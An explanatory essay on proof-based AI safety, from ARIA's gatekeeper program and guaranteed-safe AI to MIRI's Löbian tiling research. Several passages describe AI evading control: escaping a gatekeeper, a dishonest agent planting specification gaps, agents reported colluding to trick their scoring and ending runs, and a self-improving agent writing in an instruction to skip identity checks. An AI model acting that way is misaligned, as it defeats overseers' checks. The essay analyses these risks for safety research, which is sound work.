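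The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, has studied *heuristic arguments*, which are allowed to assume that events are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For example, suppose an AI does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in 1,000. Without knowing how the signals are related, one can prove only that the AI does the dangerous thing on at most one input in 1,000. The initial heuristic estimate would be one in a million. If someone then noticed that the second signal is on for half the inputs that turn on the first, the estimate would rise to one in 2,000.

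Such an estimate might reveal a danger too rare to show up in tests, and it avoids the worst-case allowances that ruin many proofs. But it could be 500 times too low, as in this example, if nobody notices how the signals are related. An underestimate matters most with an AI that might be hiding something, because its dangerous behaviour could depend on the relationships that the researchers missed.

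Another option is to replace the network with a program that can be verified. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark described a toy example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated system studied the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and the researchers then proved that the program's method adds any numbers correctly. They didn't need to prove anything about the network, because people could use the program instead. This works well for addition because everyone agrees on what a correct answer is and the program is short. A program that replaced a language model might be far too long for anyone to understand.

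### What the impossibility results rule out

Some critics argue that verifying AI is mathematically impossible, often citing Rice's theorem of 1953. By this theorem, if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a checker could determine whether any program will ever open a certain valve. We could add an instruction to open the valve at the end of a calculation that has nothing to do with valves. The new program would open the valve only if the calculation finished. The checker could therefore determine whether any calculation will finish, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

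The theorem applies to checkers that must give the right answer for every program. A checker that may answer "I don't know" can be right every time it approves a program. Engineers can then write programs that it can approve, as the seL4 team did. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. Yudkowsky hoped Friendly AI could be developed this way too.

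This answer doesn't help much with the neural networks that companies already have, because nobody designed them with a proof in mind. The main obstacle to verifying these networks is the number of possible inputs, rather than Rice's theorem. A network that takes a fixed number of values, each with limited precision, has a finite number of possible inputs, so one could in principle try them all, but in practice there are far too many.

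Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of the problem of an AI checking its own meaning or behaviour are *NP-complete*. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems that is fast in every case. The best-known example is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning "true" or "false" to each of its variables.

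A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in many others. On one set of 80 logic problems, the best program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds and the best from 2011 took 40 on the same computer. The 2026 competition included 100 neural networks that encoded random logical formulas, some with as many as 100 variables, and four verifiers solved them all. This shows that NP-completeness alone can't settle whether large models are verifiable. It doesn't show that they are, since random formulas may be easier than the problems that come up in verifying a real AI.

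### Dickson's critique and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson accepted that formal verification works for software but argued that it wouldn't soon provide strong guarantees against the main threats from AI. His first objection was that a proof is about symbols, and someone still has to show that the symbols match the world.

He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal tools to check the design of its landing computer, but they didn't prove the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%.

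Dickson's second objection was that many threats are too complicated to model. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesizers to require a proof of safety. Dickson argued that predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated.

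He also doubted that anyone could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. A proof about a power grid might assume, for instance, that every line is sound at the beginning. If one has hidden damage, the proof doesn't apply, even if its equations are right.

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of serious difficulties, but he expected much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that were far better at mathematics. This is a good reason to invest in proof, though it only partly answers Dickson, because such systems could find a proof about the grid sooner but would still need someone to inspect the lines.

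Guaranteed-safe AI doesn't always require an exact simulation, though. A proof about a power grid can cover every starting state in which up to two lines are damaged, but the controller has to be more cautious. A DNA synthesizer could reject any sequence that isn't on an approved list. Without simulating a body, its designers could prove that it follows this rule. They would still need biologists to decide what belongs on the list, and the rule would block some useful research.

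Researchers used this approach on DARPA's helicopter, adding verified software that overrides other commands to keep it inside a set area. In a demonstration, neither a disloyal maintenance worker nor a camera loaded with malicious code could make it leave. The guarantee still depends on the position sensors and the motors, so Dickson could fairly say it covers only the software. But the software limits a physical danger without a complete model of flight or the attackers.

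Dickson's criticism is strongest against Tegmark and Omohundro, who wanted to make some harms impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a limit on the probability of harm, which can allow for damaged lines and faulty sensors if someone can estimate how common they are. Neither side has an example of a proof that protects a whole society from a broad threat such as engineered viruses or mass manipulation. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification as one of several approaches but arguing that many papers claim too much for it.

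### What cheaper proof changes

AI is making it much easier to write proofs. In the vericoding benchmark that Tegmark worked on, models had to write both a program and its proof, and they succeeded 27% to 82% of the time. In a separate Dafny test, models only had to complete the proof for an existing program. Bursuc and colleagues reported that the best success rate on that test had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs are small, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can verify a whole operating system.

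AI can also build the tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and lost no points for incorrect answers. An older tool from the same university settled 1,378, partly because it entered about half as many problem sets. But nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct, so people who rely on it are trusting a large program that an AI wrote.

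AI could greatly reduce the work of proving software correct. According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct, plus nine to develop the methods and tools. If AI did nine-tenths of the proving, a similar project with the tools already in place would take about three person-years instead of 13. AI could also update the proofs whenever the code changed. This would help with the shortage of experts, who numbered fewer than 5,000 worldwide according to a 2006 study. ARIA made a similar bet when it moved money towards general tools for proof.

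Even if proofs become easier to produce, engineers will still need other ways to find out whether they have written the right specification, whether a sensor is broken or how a new virus behaves. Large neural networks may also remain impossible to verify. If the shortest proof of some fact about a network is too long for any computer to store, a better search method won't help. AI might find a shorter explanation of the network, or design a network that is easier to explain, but either would be a scientific advance as well as a saving in labour.

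Formal verification may be most practical for the ordinary software around an AI. A developer could run an unverified model in a compartment like the one that held the quadcopter's camera program, with proof that the model can't reach the network or the machinery except through approved channels. This would help contain agents that might otherwise break out of a test environment through a software bug. It wouldn't stop a model from persuading someone to do something harmful, because the model has to communicate with people to be useful.

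## How far guaranteed-safe AI revives the old hope

Provably Friendly AI and guaranteed-safe AI are both based on the view that testing can't make a very capable AI safe enough. Both rely on proof instead, but the proofs would cover different things.

| | Provably Friendly AI | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the theorem is about | Motives: the AI pursues U, and so will every successor | Effects: a stated harm is unlikely enough |
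| What it assumes | The hardware runs the software faithfully | The same, and the world model is right |
| Who finds the proof | The designers for the first machine, then each machine for the next | Any AI, trusted or not |
| Who checks the proof | A simple checker that belongs to the AI | A small checker outside the AI |
| How broad the specification is | Everything good for humanity | Usually a few harms in one setting |
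| What happens at replacement | The old version has to approve the new one | The outside checker examines the new one |

Neither theorem implies the other. A grid controller could keep blackouts below the certified limit and not care about people at all. An AI with property P and a good U could black out a city because it trusted a wrong weather forecast.

Dalrymple and colleagues chose to guarantee an AI's effects partly because they doubt that anyone can determine its motives. One reason they fear advanced AI is that it may not adopt the goals its developers give it, even if the developers specify those goals correctly. Their guarantee doesn't depend on how the developers built the AI or on whether anyone can interpret it.

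In exchange, guaranteed-safe AI proposals need far stronger assumptions about the world. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can't be exact. A broader specification therefore needs a bigger model. Their first example is translating a program from C to Rust, where most of the specification is that the new program does what the old one did. Their last is stabilizing the climate without harming ecosystems, which would require modeling much of the planet.

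The line between motives and effects isn't perfectly sharp. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers the specification that an AI has no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. Another specification uses a game in which a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows, so the AI has to learn from the human what to do. A verifier could then try to prove that the AI benefits the human in this game. But according to the paper, the game inherits many of the problems of learning human preferences from data. The paper's scale of specifications goes up to everything people might want in every context, which is close to what Yudkowsky hoped in 2004 that an AI would work out.

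Guaranteed-safe AI most clearly follows the old ideal in pairing a clever prover with a simple checker, an arrangement Yudkowsky took from chip design in 2006. He expected a single AI to invent its successor and verify it. In the 2024 plan, Dalrymple splits the work between AI systems of different strength. The checker would not catch a false assumption, so the systems that help write the world model and the specification are limited to roughly human level, and people review every change they propose. The AI that searches for proofs may be far more capable than any human, because the checker would catch a false proof.

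The AI that searches for proofs still has to be contained while it works. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested letting it act only by adding facts to a formal library, and training it only on mathematics and computer science so that it would learn little about people or the outside world. The second precaution has become harder to rely on because general-purpose models, which learn a great deal about the outside world, have become good at writing proofs.

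### Replacing the system

The two ideals differ most in how they handle a new version. Suppose grid operators replace their controller every month, and an AI designs each one. In January they want to know that the grid will be safe all year, although most of the controllers don't exist yet. If the world model is right, they can argue as follows:

1. The checker lets a controller run for a month only with a proof, in a theory T, that the chance of a blackout that month is at most 0.008%.
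2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So the chance of a blackout during the year is at most 12 × 0.008% = 0.096%, whoever designs the controllers.

The statement in step 2 caused the Löbian obstacle, because a self-modifying agent needs T to prove it and a consistent T can't. The operators don't need a proof of it, because they can trust T. The controllers don't need one either, because April's controller doesn't decide whether May's goes into service. Each certificate covers only one controller for one month.

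Replacing controllers more often doesn't have to add risk. If the operators change the controller every week, they can allow each one a 0.0019% risk, which adds up to less than 0.1% over 52 weeks. A flaw in the checker could affect every version, but that is a single shared risk.

The handover also needs a check. May's certificate might hold only if no more than two power lines are close to overheating when May's controller takes over. If April's controller leaves five lines in that state, the certificate doesn't apply, even though both controllers passed. The operators then have to keep running a controller that can handle the situation, or switch to the backup, until the grid meets that condition.

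Dalrymple also mentions a design that needs no new proof when the main controller changes. Before every action, a fast verifier confirms that a simple backup controller could still very likely return the system to safety afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, it blocks the action and the backup takes over. The backup can very likely restore safety from there, because the verifier confirmed this before the previous action. Property P also protects each step by a condition on the next, but here the condition is on the backup, so the operators can replace the main controller with any other.

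All of this works only while people control the gate. A gatekeeper is a restraint, and Yudkowsky wouldn't rely on restraining an AI by force. He wanted its own goals to keep it safe. If an AI gets around the gatekeeper, by breaking out of its computer or persuading someone to run it without a certificate, the theorem no longer applies. An AI with property P and a good U would keep pursuing good goals even after it escaped.

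The Löbian obstacle can also return if a certified AI creates other AIs. Suppose the grid controller is allowed to install software in home batteries, and its certificate has to cover any blackout that this software causes. If the battery software is an AI that acts on whatever it can prove in T, the obvious proof of the certificate needs step 2 inside T, where it isn't available. The operators can avoid this by running the battery software through the checker separately and giving it its own share of the permitted risk. That is practical for a power grid, but it would be much harder for an AI that writes code for thousands of customers, because people may not know which systems it has helped to build.

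The checker may need replacing too. An AI could prove that a faster checker accepts nothing the old one would reject, but people would have to decide whether to add axioms. In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple said he wanted a toolkit that AI systems could extend themselves, with a small trusted program still checking the proofs. AI could add a great deal to such a toolkit without changing the checker. If people also let the AI choose the checker's axioms, the problem of trusting a successor would return in its original form.

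Changes to the world model are likely to be more frequent, and the checker offers little protection against bad ones. Suppose an AI proposes lowering the model's limit on how fast demand can rise from 2 gigawatts an hour to 1. The lower limit makes every proof easier, but real demand may rise faster. The checker cannot detect such an error, so the safety of the grid depends on whoever reviews the change.

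### ARIA's program from 2024 to 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program run by the British agency ARIA, is probably the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) says the gatekeeper would itself be an AI, built with the help of advanced AI systems. The agency wanted guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, an online post that uses Dalrymple's nickname, called his plan the most credible alternative to scaling up transformers.

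Dalrymple set out to refute three claims:

- Nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world.
- An AI trained to provably meet such a specification couldn't compete economically.
- Nobody would use such an AI if ordinary AI were available.

Dalrymple also wanted countries and companies to agree to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until the danger had passed, which would mean giving up some profit. In his simplified model, each side does best by keeping to the agreement if the others do, provided that the wait is short enough and the gated AI earns enough in the meantime. He thought a wait of less than 15 years and earnings of more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI might be enough. He hoped that working demonstrations would persuade scientists around the world that this was possible. Gated AI would eventually help defend humanity against AI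 that had escaped control.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organization that would train AI to do this work. It first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. By November 2025, it had cancelled this part without choosing a winner. In the interview, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably not have selected any team. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, he quickly agreed. The money went to the tools for modelling and proof.

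ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for uses in the physical world, such as power grids, saying that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This is a serious problem for the original plan because a gatekeeper protects the public from a dangerous AI only if people can't easily get a similar AI without one. Projects from the first round could still finish. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains, which is useful groundwork but not yet a certified AI in service.

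Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026 Ammann published a new plan that aims to make society more resilient, because an international agreement now looks less likely. AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, so ARIA wants them to write proofs too. The program starts with cybersecurity and may expand to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems as the tools improve. It is due to end in late 2027.

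ARIA's newest call for proposals is narrower still. It opened after an earlier call closed in July 2026, and it continuously accepts applications from teams that use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks the software they build. Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, because power grids and water systems now use the internet to send messages that once travelled on dedicated wires.

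Work continues on some of the mathematics behind the gatekeeper. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on certifying AI agents and on certificates based on supermartingales, the mathematics behind the grid's risk score. But the program's stated goal has changed from delivering the safety standards needed for "transformational AI" to delivering fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical systems.

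ARIA changed course before anyone had built a gatekeeper for powerful AI, so none of this shows that one can't work. But it shows how much the plan depended on having enough time and limiting access to powerful AI. MIRI also ran short of time, but it turned from technical work to seeking an international agreement, while ARIA lost confidence in an agreement and put more into technical tools.

### An assumption about alignment

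The 2026 plan is meant to use AI agents without blindly trusting them, but Ammann says how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether to assume that the most advanced models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". The program therefore partly assumes the kind of good behaviour that Yudkowsky wanted to prove.

This matters even if a checker examines every proof, because the agents also help to write the specifications and choose what to prove. Suppose an agent writes a specification for a firewall and leaves out one type of message. The firewall can then pass the checker even though an attacker can exploit that type of message. An honest agent might leave such a gap by accident, but a dishonest one could choose a gap that reviewers are unlikely to notice.

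People can look for such gaps in one firewall, but Ammann wants a small team to be able to supervise a much larger fleet of agents, which will produce far more than the team can read line by line. She is funding tools that point reviewers to hidden assumptions and unusual cases. These should help, but if the tools rely on AI to decide what people need to see, that AI's motives matter again. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Karnofsky's tool in 2012.

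Dalrymple has become fairly optimistic. *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast recorded after he stepped down as director, gives his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 5%. Its title also mentions moral realism and "AI wisdom", which have more to do with an AI's character than with proofs about its effects.

### A revival or a different project

It is fair to call guaranteed-safe AI a revival of the old hope without its most difficult parts. The AI no longer has to approve its own successor, and nobody has to write down everything good for humanity before starting. The remaining hope is that a short, trusted program can check the work of a much more capable AI. Some of the same people are also involved. Omohundro, whose 2007 paper argued that AI systems would protect their goals, co-authored the 2024 framework, which cites Yudkowsky's 2001 work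 among the early warnings about advanced AI.

There is also a good case for calling guaranteed-safe AI a different project. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the separation of modelling, specification and verification to a problem-solving program from 1961, and they draw heavily on control engineering and software verification. Dalrymple also credits Eric Drexler, who proposed dividing an AI system into separate parts that specify a task, solve it and check the solution. Yudkowsky wanted to create an AI that people could safely leave in charge of its own future. The newer proposals try to make such an AI unnecessary by keeping the decision to deploy each system outside the AI.

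The 2024 plan fits the first description reasonably well, because it was meant to make very powerful AI safe to use. The 2026 plan fits the second better. A proof that a firewall blocks forged messages is valuable regardless of who wrote the firewall, but if an AI wrote it, the proof provides almost no information about that AI.

Even this is a stricter standard than a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case may include a proof, but it can also rest on tests and expert judgement.

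Other researchers are still looking for a theory of alignment itself. Tom Reed describes Resolution, a new effort that plans to pair mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists with AI that proposes conjectures, searches for counterexamples and verifies proofs. Its founders would also find it useful to prove that an alignment method faces a fundamental obstacle, since such a proof could justify slowing down or ruling out an unsafe way of training AI.

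## What the proof-based research left behind

One can judge MIRI's proof-based research by whether its theorems hold, outsiders used them, they changed the AI systems in use, its concepts spread, and it trained researchers. The theorems have held up well, and researchers in game theory and the theory of ideal agents have used several of them. The theorems have had almost no effect on working AI systems.

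### Where the theorems appeared

MIRI's researchers often posted results online long before submitting them to a journal, if they submitted them at all. Logical induction, their theory of how a limited reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements, came out as a long preprint in 2016. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, 2017) is a short version presented at a conference.

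| Result | Where it appeared | Peer reviewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Löbian obstacle and tiling agents | MIRI draft, 2013 | No |
| Probabilities for statements about one's own probabilities | MIRI draft, 2013 | No |
| Cooperation between FairBots | Preprint and workshop paper, 2014 | By the workshop |
| Model polymorphism | Conference on artificial general intelligence, 2014 | Yes |
| Reflection in the HOL4 theorem prover | Conference on interactive theorem proving, 2015 | Yes |
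| Reflective oracles | Conference on logic and rationality, 2015 | Yes |
| Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length | Preprint, 2016; *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | Yes |
| Logical induction | Preprint, 2016; conference paper, 2017 | The short version |

The lack of peer review matters little for the Löbian obstacle itself, which follows from a theorem that logicians had accepted since 1955. The obstacle had also drawn a response from outside MIRI by the end of 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* calls MIRI's ways around the obstacle clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor".

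### Who used them

Game theorists have taken the work furthest. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a team led from ETH Zürich used Lean to formalize the theory of programs that read each other's code, so that a machine could check it. They also worked out what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a problem that Critch and colleagues had left open in 2022. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects.

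Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. If the proof system treats the two words alike, any proof that CupodBot cooperates has a mirror image of the same length, which proves that DupocBot defects. If DupocBot found the first proof, it would cooperate, although the mirror image proves that it defects. This can't happen in a system that proves only true statements, so neither program finds a proof. As a result, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

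The team then gave each program only partial information about its opponent, as when an AI knows only which company built the other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information led to more cooperation. They see this as a danger, because if one AI is supposed to report another's misbehaviour, cooperation between the two defeats the purpose. They cite reports from 2026 that OpenAI's agents worked together to trick the system scoring them, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others. Those agents didn't prove theorems about each other's code, so the theory offers an analogy for their behaviour, not an explanation of it.

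Reflective oracles have had the most prominent users. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call them a "landmark mathematical construction". Most of the team work at Google, and one member is Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal agent. Their problem was that an agent can be sure of learning how its world works only if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. This is hard to arrange when the world contains other agents trying to predict the first, because each agent's hypotheses must then include minds as complicated as its own.

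A reflective oracle gets around this by sometimes answering at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the oracle's answers match the program's behavior on average. Using reflective oracles, Meulemans and colleagues showed that ideal agents can predict one another consistently. They also found that an agent facing an identical copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma can have good reason to cooperate, because it expects the copy to choose as it does. Their idea of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about comes from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*.

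People with no need to flatter MIRI do use this work, but it remains theory about agents with unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate the oracle more closely the longer it runs. The paper leaves open how such an agent would treat its own improvement, which was MIRI's original question.

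Uptake elsewhere is more limited. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers new logics to address the Löbian obstacle. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, cites three MIRI papers. But researchers working on self-improving AI tend to cite the obstacle and then take a different approach, as in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* and the paper by Moser and colleagues. Such citations are evidence that a concept spread, but not that anyone applied a tiling theorem.

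Dewey doubted most of this research but was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory. He based this mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had studied the work seriously. The work had won fewer supporters in the profession than he would expect of a promising theory, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication.

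No AI system in general use is known to depend on a tiling theorem, a reflective oracle or logical induction, and building one was not the immediate aim of the research. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers that reason about themselves was "in no way the goal". He hoped instead to nudge people who verify software towards tools for systems that change themselves. Kumar was leading a follow-up project to that end, but it was going slowly because the theorem prover needed work.

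### The 2016 reviews

Soares was answering an unusually thorough outside assessment. Before deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months and received five. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah reviewed the four written results. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student served as anonymous outside reviewers. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and only Christiano and Dewey assessed it.

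Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of three papers:

- Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in HOL4.
- "Inductive Coherence", a method for giving mathematical claims probabilities that respect logic. If two claims can't both be true, for example, their probabilities add up to at most 1.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", a method for learning from patterns. After seeing many digits of π, a reasoner should think a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3, even without a proof.

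Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared all the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The HOL4 paper was the exception. Its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it, but pointed out that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program. A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" found gaps in the main proof and suspected that the authors could fix them with considerable effort. One author later posted clarifications.

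The advisers were more critical of the work's relevance, and generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making advanced AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One adviser also questioned the interest in what a reasoner eventually gets right. A system that will correct all its errors in the long run may still be dangerously overconfident today, and missing a pattern can be safe if the system reports that it is unsure.

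Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 instead. Its reasons for making the grant had more to do with the organization than with the papers. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI early and in detail, few others worked on it full-time, and a grant might bring in more researchers who thought differently from those at the big laboratories.

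MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called most of the criticisms reasonable. But it held that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" were more important than the reviewers thought, because they had led directly to logical induction. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. He was interested in the conflict between the simplest way to respect logic and the simplest way to learn from patterns, and said that trying to combine them had produced the stronger theory.

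This answer gained some support the next year. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation wrote a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy (2017) granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because of that review. The funder remained sceptical of the research as a whole, but now thought it had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

The 2016 reviewers probably underrated two stepping stones. That doesn't answer their doubts about relevance, because a better theorem about mathematical uncertainty doesn't make neural networks any easier to align. Nobody reviewed the 2013 tiling paper or the work on cooperation by proof, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid papers that Christiano might have co-written.

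### Two verdicts

Supporters say the work clarified what a stable agent would have to be. Yudkowsky told the reviewers in advance that most of the benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for others to see that they are open. He expected techniques that people could use in a safe AI to have cores simple enough to explain in three paragraphs. The Löbian obstacle does well by this standard. The problem was easy to miss before 2013, but anyone who has followed the argument knows why a careful AI can't simply trust its own proofs and what it would have to give up.

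In late 2025, a MIRI employee answering donors' questions called the team that did this research "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also admitted that a later research push had produced essentially nothing, though it had been the right bet. The claim about influence is true of a small group of theorists, including some at Google, but it looks exaggerated for the field at large, where most people train neural networks and don't need these ideas.

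Critics say the field used scarce years to study a kind of AI that never arrived. An early warning came in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which summarized the tiling result and then noted that AI's recent success had come from a shift away from logic towards statistical learning. Critics also call the focus on Löb's theorem self-defeating perfectionism. Engineers already prove complicated software correct without a logic that can prove its own soundness, and MIRI could have asked how far that practice extends to programs that rewrite themselves.

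MIRI spent only $1.65 million in 2015, but it was one of very few groups working on these risks, so its choices determined how a large share of the field's effort was used.

Soares identified two disagreements behind the different verdicts. He thought it would be very hard to align an AI smarter than humans without understanding the principles by which it reasons. He was also more optimistic than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Deep learning came first, which counts against his optimism about basic research. Nobody knows yet whether he was right about the difficulty of alignment.

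The MIRI employee argued in 2025 that the choice between hand-written and learned AI had never been central to MIRI's case. On this view, any system powerful enough to do what people want from it is hard to make safe, and deep learning makes the problem worse. This may be a good defence of MIRI's warnings, but it does little to defend the proofs, which concern agents with axioms or a known rule for making decisions. The relevance of the proofs depends heavily on whether anyone builds such agents.

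The criticism that MIRI wasted years on this research seems stronger for the later years than for the earlier ones. In 2013 there was little established research on aligning learned systems that MIRI's mathematicians could have joined. By 2016, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and others had published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of problems that researchers could study in machine learning, and MIRI had announced its own machine-learning programme, so continuing with agent theory after that meant passing up a known alternative.

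### The people who went on

Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with inspiring or assisting a number of researchers who were doing useful work. It is hard to say how many of them were drawn in by the proofs, since MIRI also wrote for the public and ran events. Among the people involved in the research, Critch carried cooperation by proof into the theory that the Zürich team has now formalized. Christiano, who had worked on reflection with MIRI, later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies heuristic arguments.

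Demski, a former MIRI researcher, has stayed closest to the original question. In late 2024 he offered to mentor volunteers on the tiling problem for ten hours a week over several months, though he had no funding for it. He considered tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, because it directly addresses when one mind can justifiably trust another. He thought the results so far had a long way to go before they could yield concrete advice that wasn't obvious. He could imagine solving the version about AI systems trusting each other without learning much about when people should trust an AI.

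Demski thinks that reasoning like Löb's may still help to explain cooperation, though he hopes to replace Löb's theorem with a result called Payor's lemma. With □x again meaning "x is provable", the lemma says that if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x. The proof is short:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), which is true of any x.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distribution from step 1.
3. ⊢ □x → x, from step 2 and the assumption.
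4. ⊢ □(□x → x), by necessitation from step 3.
5. ⊢ x, from step 4 and the assumption.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x be "x is provable". If each program cooperates once it has proved □x → x, then □(□x → x) → x holds, and by Payor's Lemma they all cooperate. Unlike the usual proof of Löb's theorem, the lemma's proof needs no self-referential sentence and no internal necessitation. Demski hopes that cooperation based on the lemma will be more robust.

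### When AI systems build their successors

Demski's question has become more practical now that AI agents make lasting changes to themselves. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that revise their own models, memories, tools and instructions, and sometimes the procedure that produces the revisions. It warns that when a system changes that procedure, earlier safety checks may no longer hold.

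One experiment they describe shows how a safety rule can disappear over generations. It used Hyperagents, in which one agent improves another and can also edit how it does so. Researchers planted tasks involving websites that certified their own identity instead of relying on a trusted authority. The improving agent then added a permanent instruction to skip the identity check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

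Existing tiling theorems wouldn't have prevented this, because they assume an agent knows what its changes will do. But this is the kind of failure Yudkowsky worried about, and it is why property P also covers approving successors.

Moser and colleagues relate their limits on self-improvement to MIRI's work on tiling and Vingean reflection, which they describe as a study of when an agent can reason about its successors without becoming inconsistent or too cautious. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how strictly to test a new version, because a lax test lets through changes like the skipped identity check and a very strict one rejects most real improvements.

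This strengthens the case for studying trust between successive systems, though it strengthens the case for MIRI's particular theorems less. It also leaves less time for theory that Demski considers far from practical use. Experiments could help sooner. Pu and colleagues found that research on systems that revise their own improvement procedure focuses more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints survive and people can still step in. Researchers could measure all three in the same system, over enough generations to see whether a rule that holds in the first version still holds in the last.
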